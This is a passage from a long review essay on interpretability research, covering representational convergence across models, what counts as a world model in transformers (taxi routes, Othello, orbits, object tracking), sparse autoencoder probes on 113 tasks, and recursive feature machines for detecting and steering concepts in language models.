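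The interventions show that later layers use this space. The researchers subtracted the activation for "Bad" from the one for "Good" and added the result to Llama-3's activations while it continued Spanish or Chinese text. This changed the sentiment about as effectively as using the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words. In 159 places where a Python program calls `range(end)`, they also added the activation for "start" minus the one for "end". At the best strength, Llama-2 wrote `range(0, end)` instead in 67% of them.

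In another test, Wu and colleagues used English number words to make a model complete "4=1+" with 2 instead of 3. The model then usually added "+1" to make the sum correct, and the whole procedure worked more than 90% of the time at the best strength. They take the correction as a sign that they had changed the model's reasoning, but the changed digit is better evidence, because the model could produce the correction just from the "4=1+2" it had already written.

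The hub doesn't need a dominant language. BLOOM, a model trained on a more balanced mix of languages, also gave translations similar activations, though the logit lens usually decoded them into meaningless symbols. These results show that training can lead a model to represent inputs similarly even when it could have kept them separate. But they only compare representations within one model at a time, so they can't show that separately trained models converge.

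### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) worry in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that training often fails to do this. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's value at every pixel also produces a picture, so the researchers could see everything each neuron does.

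The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they found interesting, without a set target, and software bred new networks from their choices with random changes. Kumar and colleagues then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, until the skull image it produced looked identical to the first network's.

The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network builds the two sides from an irregular patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while doing so in the trained network smears the picture.

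Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation, because the network learned one idea, the shape of half a skull, in separate pieces (fractured), and changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent (entangled). One objection is that some rotation of the activations may reveal more order than single neurons do. The researchers checked other coordinates, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The bred skull still varied in sensible ways and the trained one still didn't, which answers the objection fairly well.

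The skull comparison is much harder to apply to large models. The trained network learned only one picture and saw every pixel of it, so its task did not reward symmetry. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models that perform many tasks, so it predicts little about this network. Gradient descent may not have caused the bloat, because an earlier experiment that bred networks towards a Picbreeder image as a fixed target also gave bloated results. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that aiming at a single target matters more than the training method.

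Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different procedures for the two, although a single unreliable procedure could also be sensitive to wording. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. They say it may have unified its counting, or may just have had more examples to cover the gaps. Outputs can't settle the question if failures count as evidence of fracture but successes don't count against it. Settling it takes internal evidence, some of which points against fracture. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reuses ordinary addition to count months.

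### What the alignment scores measure

Critics in 2026 mostly accept that models have something in common, but question how well similarity scores measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to similarity. When the number of samples is fixed, CKA rises with the number of dimensions, even for random activations. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among those pairs will be higher by chance.

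Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the photographs, then repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. If only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed $\tau$, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

With $\tau=0.20$, a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.125. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They say that convergence in the overall geometry "largely disappears", which is a little strong for a correlation of 0.45. Huh and colleagues had relied mainly on neighbours, so their central result still holds after the correction.

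In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) challenge the neighbour score itself. In a collection of 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbours aren't very similar to it. A photograph of a car may match another car only because there are no others in the collection. With millions of images, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make, so both matches are good but they don't overlap.

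They enlarged the collection to 15 million items, keeping the same 1,024 queries and $k=10$. The score between a vision model and a language model dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so scores don't fall to near zero just because the collection is large. The score between vision and language stayed stable when $k$ was always 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so on this account the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is rather coarse.

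A score of 0.008 is still far above chance. By simple arithmetic it is about 12,000 times the expected overlap, though Koepke and colleagues put the figure at about 800. They rightly answer that beating chance shows only partial agreement, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. But Huh and colleagues claimed only that models are converging, so the trend is more important than the size of any one score.

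Koepke and colleagues tested the trend with 55 language models. On the original 1,024 items, older models that did better on four tests of reasoning and knowledge also aligned better with vision models, but this didn't hold for newer models. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing the newer models' average. The trend partly continued with two measures closer to plain text prediction. All these comparisons used one family of vision models, which might limit the alignment scores.

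Koepke and colleagues also tested whether short captions were the problem. Longer captions helped, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words. They measured agreement with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two models' rankings of the distances between all pairs of items. Agreement between vision and language models reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement between vision models. They say the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Their figures support this less clearly than they suggest, because the gap is similar at both levels. Agreement was 77 to 85% of the vision models' level within categories and about 84% between categories. Their evidence from the growing collection is stronger.

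### Measures, facts and experiments

Much of the disagreement comes from the words "global" and "local". *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds strong global and weaker local alignment between language models. This appears to be the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found, but they compared language models with vision models and used different measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tests relationships and distances separately, each at both scales, to avoid this confusion. There is also no agreement on how much overlap counts as convergence, so it is unclear whether 0.16 is a high score.

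Researchers also disagree about what the models converge on, which better alignment scores wouldn't resolve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but sees no consensus on the endpoint. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic reading, arguing that representations can't converge to events in the world because events aren't representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that statistical similarity can't determine what a representation is about, and suggests studying how a system uses the representation in a task.

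One open question is whether detailed agreement between vision and language models keeps growing as both improve. To find out, researchers could test a series of increasingly capable vision and language models on millions of images, with captions that mention details such as pose. They would correct the agreement scores by shuffling, then divide them by the agreement between two models of the same kind. The ratio should keep rising even for small $k$ if Huh and colleagues are right, but level off well below 1 if Koepke and colleagues are right.

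The other question is whether broader training repairs fractured representations. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, and so on, to see whether it eventually learns that skulls are symmetric. Researchers could train several networks at each stage, measure how well they align, and check whether changing a weight preserves the symmetry. Alignment might rise even though changing a weight still breaks the symmetry, which would mean that alignment scores can't detect fracture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations match on everything observed but respond differently to an intervention. The equivalent test in a language model would be to find an edit that adds one to a count of chickens and see whether it also adds one to a count of pencils.

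## When does decodable information amount to a world model?

Linear probes can recover the locations of places from Llama-2, the contents of beakers from T5, and the direction a robot faces from a small transformer that writes programs. Some researchers call such results evidence of a world model, but they don't agree on what a world model is. Quanta Magazine compares it to a snow globe, a miniature of the environment inside an AI system that the system uses to try out decisions. A list of facts about the environment wouldn't fit that description. Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, defines it as a framework, possibly inaccurate or incomplete, that a system uses to track what is happening in the world. So two people can accept the same probe result but disagree about whether the network has a world model.

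### From map to simulation

*Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024), a talk for a summer course, compares three models of the solar system instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. A printed map shows the planets' sizes and distances. A reader can use it to work out things nobody wrote down in advance, such as how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury, but not where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can predict the next eclipse, but its gears fix the orbits, so it can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. That requires a full physical simulation, which computes the motion of every body from the forces between them and can start from any arrangement. The simulation needs far more computation and is harder to set up.

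Andreas therefore treats being a model as a matter of degree. A better model answers more complicated questions and leaves less of the work to its user. He places language models between the map and the orrery, and thinks they get closer to simulation only with extra computation, such as using tools or writing out their reasoning. When researchers edit a language model so that it names Sundar Pichai as head of Apple, its representation of Google doesn't change to match. Andreas compares this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it somewhere else.

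### Conditions on the representation

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes conditions for showing whether a network built a world model and whether it uses it. Grading the world model by the questions it can answer doesn't show either. The paper presents the conditions as a way to test for world models of Andreas's map type.

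Suppose the world is in state $w$. The network receives data $x=\alpha(w)$, such as a text, computes activations $z=f_1(x)$, and turns them into an output $y=f_2(z)$. The activations contain a world model if a simple function $g$ recovers a simple description $\varphi$ of the world:

$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)=\varphi(w).$$

For a robot vacuum cleaner, $w$ is a real living room, $x$ is the camera's picture of it, and $\varphi(w)$ is the robot's position on a floor plan. In practice $g$ is usually a linear probe.

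Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers $\varphi(w)$ directly from the data. It is "emergent" only if no equally simple function recovers it from the output, which excludes a network that represents coordinates only because it was trained to print them. It is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it predictably, which researchers can test by editing the activations. A "local" world model works only for some inputs. They give the beaker experiments as an example, since nobody has shown that the representation affects how the model handles text about anything else.

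The condition about learning is stricter than it looks. The researchers cite a theorem by Floris Takens, which implies that a long enough series of single measurements usually contains the full state of the system that produced it. Suppose a network reads a planet's position at regular intervals, and a probe finds the planet's velocity in the activations. The difference between two successive positions already gives the approximate velocity, so the network may only have preserved its input.

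A table of city coordinates shows how the two approaches differ. If a network stores the latitude and longitude of 1,000 cities, those 2,000 numbers are enough to calculate the distances between all 499,500 pairs of cities. The table is therefore a map in Andreas's sense, but it isn't a simulation, because changing Paris's coordinates to a point on the coast wouldn't change the city's climate or railways.

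The table meets Li and colleagues' basic definition, since reading off two numbers is a simple function. It isn't learned if the coordinates came with the input, and it isn't emergent if the network's task is to print them. It is causal if the network uses it to produce answers, in which case raising Marseille's stored latitude above Lille's should reverse the network's answer that Lille is north of Marseille.

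The coordinates decoded from Llama-2 meet some of these conditions better than others. They are plausibly emergent, because predicting the next word rarely requires outputting a latitude. Li and colleagues say more work is needed to show that they are learned, because word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear map. Barenholtz's comparison with static word vectors suggests that Llama-2 adds information, mainly about which country a place is in. The causal evidence is much better for dates, which Modell edited on a large scale, than for places, where it comes from switching off single neurons.

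### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Li and colleagues deliberately define a world model by what is inside the network. They point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table without having a model of the game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues, including MIT's Mullainathan and Rambachan, test behaviour instead. Their principle is that histories leading to the same situation must allow the same futures. For example, two taxis bound for the same address that reach the same corner by different streets have the same legal ways to continue.

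Checking only whether a model's next move is legal can miss a complete failure to track the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but if each column has room for 1,000 discs, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. Two different positions may allow the same moves until hundreds of moves later.

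The researchers therefore compare longer continuations. They count a continuation as "allowed" by the network if the network gives every step a probability above 1%. The compression score is the share of pairs of histories ending in the same state for which the network allows the same continuations. The other two measures use histories that end in different states. Distinction recall is the share of the real differences in possible continuations that the network reproduces, and distinction precision is the share of the differences in the network's allowed continuations that are real.

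The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections on their map. They trained some networks only on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after they altered the street lengths, and others on random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
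|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found a shortest route for 97% of new journeys, and a linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time. But when two routes reached the same intersection and had the same destination, the network allowed the same continuations only 10% of the time. Decoding the taxi's location therefore doesn't show that the network treats different routes to that location as equivalent.

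Vafa and colleagues also drew street maps from the networks' routes, using real streets wherever they could. The map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate gave a much better map, so occasional errors don't explain these flaws.

To test whether incoherence matters in practice, the researchers forced detours by replacing some of each network's chosen turns with other legal ones. When 1% of turns were detours, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of all turns were detours.

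The random-walk network complicates the argument because it coped very well with detours, despite failing half of the compression tests and producing a map with impossible streets. The compression score is strict, since one wrongly allowed continuation fails a pair, and a network can apparently score 0.50 and still navigate reliably. The networks trained on shortest routes also never saw a taxi recover from a wrong turn, so their failure may come from gaps in the training data rather than a limit on what transformers can learn.

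Eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier, had a similar problem with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. The best of the eight, a version of Qwen 1.5, did so 53% of the time.

### Orbits without gravity

Astronomers could predict the planets' positions from Kepler's ellipses before Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also moved from prediction to a more general law. They used what they call an inductive bias probe, which doesn't read activations, despite its name. A few examples never determine a rule, so a learner has to fill in the gaps, and its inductive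 bias is its tendency to fill them in one way rather than another.

One of their simpler tests involves an agent that moves left or right along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The histories "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a small set of labelled histories, and record its labels for new ones. Then they repeat this with other random labels. If the network generalizes by position, it should give those two histories the same label every time. Let $\phi(x)$ be the position after history $x$, and $\hat m_D$ the network after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two measures are

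$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$
$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB is high if the network treats move histories that lead to the same position alike, and D-IB is high if it separates histories that lead to different positions. In the published scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer whose top predictions were always legal moves scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

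Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine how a system moves. The fine-tuned transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

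They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law is

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

but for one sample of solar systems the search returned $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all equally meaningless. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

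This is good evidence that accurate prediction didn't give the network a usable law of gravity, but the force test may be partly unfair. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the network could infer very little about that mass from the planet's positions. The force on the planet is proportional to its mass, and the comparison model received the masses directly. Acceleration would have been a fairer target because it hardly depends on the planet's own mass. The five formulas are also weak evidence for the researchers' further claim that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. Symbolic regression on poor predictions could easily return a different formula each time even if the network had no laws.

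The result also doesn't show that neural networks in general can't learn gravity from orbits. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data using a network with his laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the plain transformer failed, which it describes as still unclear. Its title suggests that inductive biases guide which world model a transformer learns.

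### Othello networks

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Kenneth Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and others trained transformers on lists of moves and found that probes could read the board from the models' activations. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026), these representations support predictions even for boards that no game can reach, which would be unlikely if the network had only memorized common sequences.

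Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested two of these networks. The one trained on synthetic games did well on both compression and distinction, and still played almost perfectly when the researchers forced changes to its moves. The one trained on championship games did badly on both measures and failed immediately when they changed its moves. The older tests, a probe for the board and a check that the next move is legal, had shown little difference between the two networks. As with the taxi routes, varied and rather aimless training data produced the more coherent model, possibly because skilled players and efficient drivers use only a small part of what the rules allow.

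The inductive bias probe gave worse results. In the 2025 study, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks don't use the board as a basis for new tasks. But a transformer with random starting weights, fine-tuned on the same tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Since it hadn't been pretrained on Othello games, a fairly high score can't be evidence of a world model. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that pretraining didn't make the transformer more likely to generalize by board position.

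Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, but the board it produced usually allowed the same next moves as the real one. They suggest that the networks recover "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal, and group together boards that allow the same moves. A network that kept track only of which moves are currently legal would soon make mistakes, because two boards that allow the same moves now can allow different ones later in the game. The fine-tuned network may therefore represent more of the board than it uses when it learns a new task.

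Li and colleagues don't think these mixed results rule out a world model. They acknowledge that Othello networks use brittle heuristics alongside their representation of the board, and describe this as a world model that only partly explains the network's behaviour. They suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems. Marcus also accepts that world models can be incomplete. The dispute is therefore more about whether a partial model includes what a task needs than about whether it counts as a world model.

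### Keeping track of objects

Two 2026 studies of ordinary language models appear to conflict on this question. Drożdż and Heilbron gave models and 48 people short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between places such as a box, a bag and a drawer. They tested each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to two continuations, one in which the character takes the object from the right place and one in which she takes it from a wrong place. People chose correctly 79% of the time. Pythia reached human-level accuracy with only 410 million parameters and 90% with 12 billion, and Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect.

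Replacing the objects with made-up words or unlikely things, such as a volcano in a drawer, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points. The models therefore don't rely on knowing where keys are usually found. But the people had at most 40 seconds to read and 15 to answer, whereas the models could draw on the whole text. In the published examples, a reader can also answer by finding the object's last move and naming its destination, without tracking anything else in the room. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that their test can't identify the models' method.

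In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how CodeLlama-13B tracks objects in stories about seven numbered boxes. Each story lists what the boxes contain, adds, removes and moves some objects, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". If the model updated the boxes as it read, its activation at the end should encode where every object is. Linear probes for each object's location were right less than 30% of the time for objects the story had mentioned, where chance is about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box named at the end were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. The model apparently gathers the information it needs once it learns which box the question is about, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes.

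The same study found that when a story removes an object from a box, the model marks the object with a kind of tag that later makes the model less likely to name it for *any* box. This works in the standard stories because each object appears in only one place. Tang and colleagues predicted that the method would fail in three other kinds of story, and tested 300 of each. They also tried erasing the tag wherever the model had wrongly left out the object.

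| Story | CodeLlama-13B drops the object | Llama-3.1-70B drops it | Erasing the tag restores it (13B) | Erasing the tag restores it (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and someone "removes" it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and someone removes one of them | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Someone removes the peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

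These failures are good evidence for the tag, because the researchers predicted them from the model's internals and could partly repair them by changing those internals. The larger model failed less often, and almost never on the peach, so its 50% repair rate for the peach comes from only about three stories.

The model's answer to the hat story also violates the principle behind the taxi tests. Removing a hat from a box that doesn't contain it changes nothing, so the model should answer as if that sentence weren't there. A person might wonder whether the story had a mistake in it, but wouldn't normally conclude that the hat had vanished from Box 3. The tidying stories contain no such cases, so the two studies are compatible. A model can find an object's last destination very reliably without keeping a record of the whole room and updating it after each sentence.

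### What each side would accept

Under Li and colleagues' criteria, evidence for a world model would be decisive if a simple probe could recover a state from the activations but not from the input, and if editing that state changed the output to match. Their framework allows a model to meet these criteria for only some inputs.

Vafa and colleagues wouldn't consider a probe result enough, because several different states may be readable from the same activations, and the probe doesn't show which one the network uses. By their measures, an orbit network would have to generalize from small datasets much as the comparison model does, and a taxi network would have to allow the same continuations after every route to the same corner. Andreas's scale sets no threshold, but a language model would rank higher on it if editing one fact also updated the facts that depend on it, so that putting Pichai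 in charge of Apple also left Google needing a new chief executive. Marcus complains that language models lack "dynamically updated" models of the world. Probes that found the location of every object after each sentence would answer part of that complaint, but CodeLlama failed that test.

The taxi networks would be a good place to combine these tests. Researchers could find two routes to the same corner that a network continues differently, then copy the part of the activations that represents the location from one route to the other. If the network then continued both routes in the same way, the original difference must have come from small differences between its two representations of the location, which the probe had ignored. If it still continued them differently, it must also be using something else about the route. Copying in the location of another corner would test whether the network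 uses this representation at all. If it does, it should choose turns that are legal at the new corner.

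## Do the findings yield better tools?

An engineer who wants to know whether a chatbot's next answer is false may not care whether the chatbot has a world model. Casper wanted researchers to test interpretability methods against simpler ones on practical tasks like this, but his group's trojan benchmark used an image classifier. Other MIT researchers have since made such comparisons on language models. Tegmark's group tested sparse autoencoders, one of the field's most popular tools. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues in San Diego developed a new way to detect and steer concepts.

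### Sparse autoencoders on 113 tasks

If an SAE splits activations into the concepts a model uses, a probe built on those concepts should need less data and be less affected by bad data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark and Neel Nanda, tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B, and the main ones also used Llama-3.1-8B.

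To build an SAE probe, the researchers took the activation at the last token of each prompt and ran it through a published autoencoder. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to those features. The five baselines, which used the raw activation instead, were ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour method, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a small neural network.

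The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. With several SAE probes and 113 tasks, some SAE probe will win somewhere by luck, so the researchers counted gains in a way they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they picked the method with the best score on validation data, then recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines $B$ to choose from and once with the SAE probes $S$ added:

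$$\text{gain}=\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of } B\cup S)-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of } B).$$

Adding an SAE probe to the set of candidate methods can make results worse. This happens if the probe is chosen because it does slightly better than logistic regression in validation, but then does worse on the test.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
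| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5 to 95% positive examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Shifted inputs | Eight tasks with translated or altered test prompts | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

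With plenty of balanced data, validation selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage in any of the four difficult conditions, and often did worse than logistic regression on shifted inputs.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then made a comparable improvement to the baselines by adding a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

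### Why a readable feature can lose

One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The SAE had a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms", which scored 0.99 in English. Its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. The label was accurate for English but didn't indicate that the feature would fail in another language.

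An SAE feature can also leave out useful information from the activation. Suppose the average activations of two classes differ by 0.6 along one direction and 0.8 along another, with random scatter of 0.5 in every direction. A logistic regression that uses both directions reaches an AUC of 0.92. A probe on a feature that follows only the first direction reaches 0.80, however clear the feature's meaning is. The feature probe could still do better if training data were too scarce for the logistic regression to find the right direction, but on average it didn't, even when data was scarce.

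Some of the labels were wrong too. One feature identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label described it as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

Features can still help people find problems they weren't looking for. In a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature repeatedly conflicted with the official labels, and the feature often seemed to be right. A majority vote of three language models rejected 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression exposed many of the same errors, so the researchers don't count this as a distinct advantage for SAEs. But the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabeled sentences. It must have been less accurate on the others, because the two were about equally accurate overall.

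This is closer to what supporters say SAEs are for. Bricken and colleagues suggested using features to find faults in datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues cite studies in which features helped to remove bias from a classifier and to find unwanted preferences in a model that scores answers. They grant that an SAE can separate many independent features, while an ordinary probe finds only a single broad one. They also point out that even a perfect list of a model's real features might improve probes only slightly. The study is therefore strong evidence against using current SAEs to detect already labelled concepts, but much weaker evidence about using them to discover new ones.

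### How a recursive feature machine finds a concept

Radhakrishnan starts from the concept instead. In MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, he compares unsupervised methods to fishing for one species with a big net and sorting through the rest of the catch, and his team's method to using "bait for the right species". He, Daniel Beaglehole, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin published the method in *Science* in February 2026. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an early version, gives the mathematics.

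The method needs prompts with the concept, labelled 1, and prompts without it, labelled 0. For each layer, it trains a kernel predictor, which scores a new activation $z$ by comparing it with every training activation $x_i$:

$$f(z)=\sum_i\alpha_i\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac1L\sqrt{(z-x_i)^\top M\,(z-x_i)}\Big).$$

Nearby training examples count most. The weights $\alpha_i$ make the predictor reproduce the training labels, $L$ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance, and the matrix $M$ sets how much a difference in each direction counts. At first $M$ treats all directions alike. The method then calculates the gradient of $f$ at each training activation, which shows how the prediction would respond to small changes there, and replaces $M$ with the average outer product of those gradients:

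$$M_{\text{new}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

Suppose activations have two numbers and the gradients at four training points are $(2,0)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(2,0)$. Then

$$M_{\text{new}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the next round, a difference of 1 in the first number counts as a distance of 2, and the same difference in the second counts as only 0.71. This makes the predictor more sensitive to differences in the direction that mattered. Repeating these two steps gives a recursive feature machine (RFM). The leading eigenvector of the final $M$, here $(1,0)$, is the concept vector.

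Averaging the outer products of gradients, instead of the gradients, prevents opposite gradients from cancelling. If a concept is present only at intermediate values of some quantity, the prediction rises on one side of that range and falls on the other. Gradients of $2$ and $-2$ average to zero, but their squares average to $4$. But an eigenvector has no preferred sign, so someone still has to choose which direction to steer. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), which uses RFMs as one of several ways to find a steering vector, picks the sign that makes the projection correlate positively with the label.

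To steer a model, the method adds a multiple of each layer's concept vector to the activations at every position. To monitor a model, it projects the activations at each layer onto that layer's leading eigenvectors, then trains a final predictor on the projections from all layers.

### What the vectors can do

According to MIT News, the *Science* study covered 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, expert roles, fondness for particular places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor. The team used open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, but couldn't test closed ones such as Claude. Steering improved translation from Python to C++, but it can also weaken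 a model's safeguards.

The early version compares RFMs with simpler methods in detail. The table shows accuracy on three of its benchmarks. The first three methods combine activations from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, while GPT-4o receives only the text.

| Task | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting made-up answers (HaluEval) | 93.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% | 65.2% |
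| Spotting texts with at least one made-up claim (FAVA) | 68.4% | 66.1% | 61.4% | 66.9% |
| Sorting questions likely to cause errors into six types (HaluEval-Wild) | 64.5% | 63.7% | 66.7% | 46.2% |

On HaluEval, all three trained monitors beat GPT-4o by nearly 30 points, while the RFM beat logistic regression by only 0.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on activations rather than from the choice of the RFM. The comparison with GPT-4o also favours the monitors, because they were trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark and GPT-4o had only a prompt. On FAVA, the RFM's lead over GPT-4o is smaller than the variation between test runs.

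Combining layers often helped too. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the best single layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.850 with an RFM and 0.669 with linear regression. Combining layers raised linear regression's score to 0.825, closing most of the gap without a nonlinear predictor. Nobody has reported adding RFM probes to the 113-task quiver, which would be a harder test than these benchmarks.

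RFMs have a clearer advantage in steering. Beaglehole and colleagues used vectors to make models rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, and GPT-4o rated the results. RFM vectors got higher ratings overall than vectors from linear regression, logistic regression and the difference of means. Vectors from principal component analysis never produced a valid program. The researchers ran 15 of the top-rated programs. Fourteen worked, and the other worked after they removed an extra bracket. All five methods did about equally well at translating between human languages.

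Steering can also be used to make a model give false answers. When a Llama model was steered towards Isaac Newton and asked about the American football player Cam Newton, it replied that Cam Newton was an English mathematician who wrote the *Principia*. This false answer is convincing evidence that steering controlled the model's output.

A vector trained to detect a concept can also steer a model to produce it, but Beaglehole and colleagues call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question. English and Chinese text, for example, are trivially easy to tell apart, but the researchers see no reason in advance why the direction that separates them should also translate one into the other.

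### Steering that depends on one token

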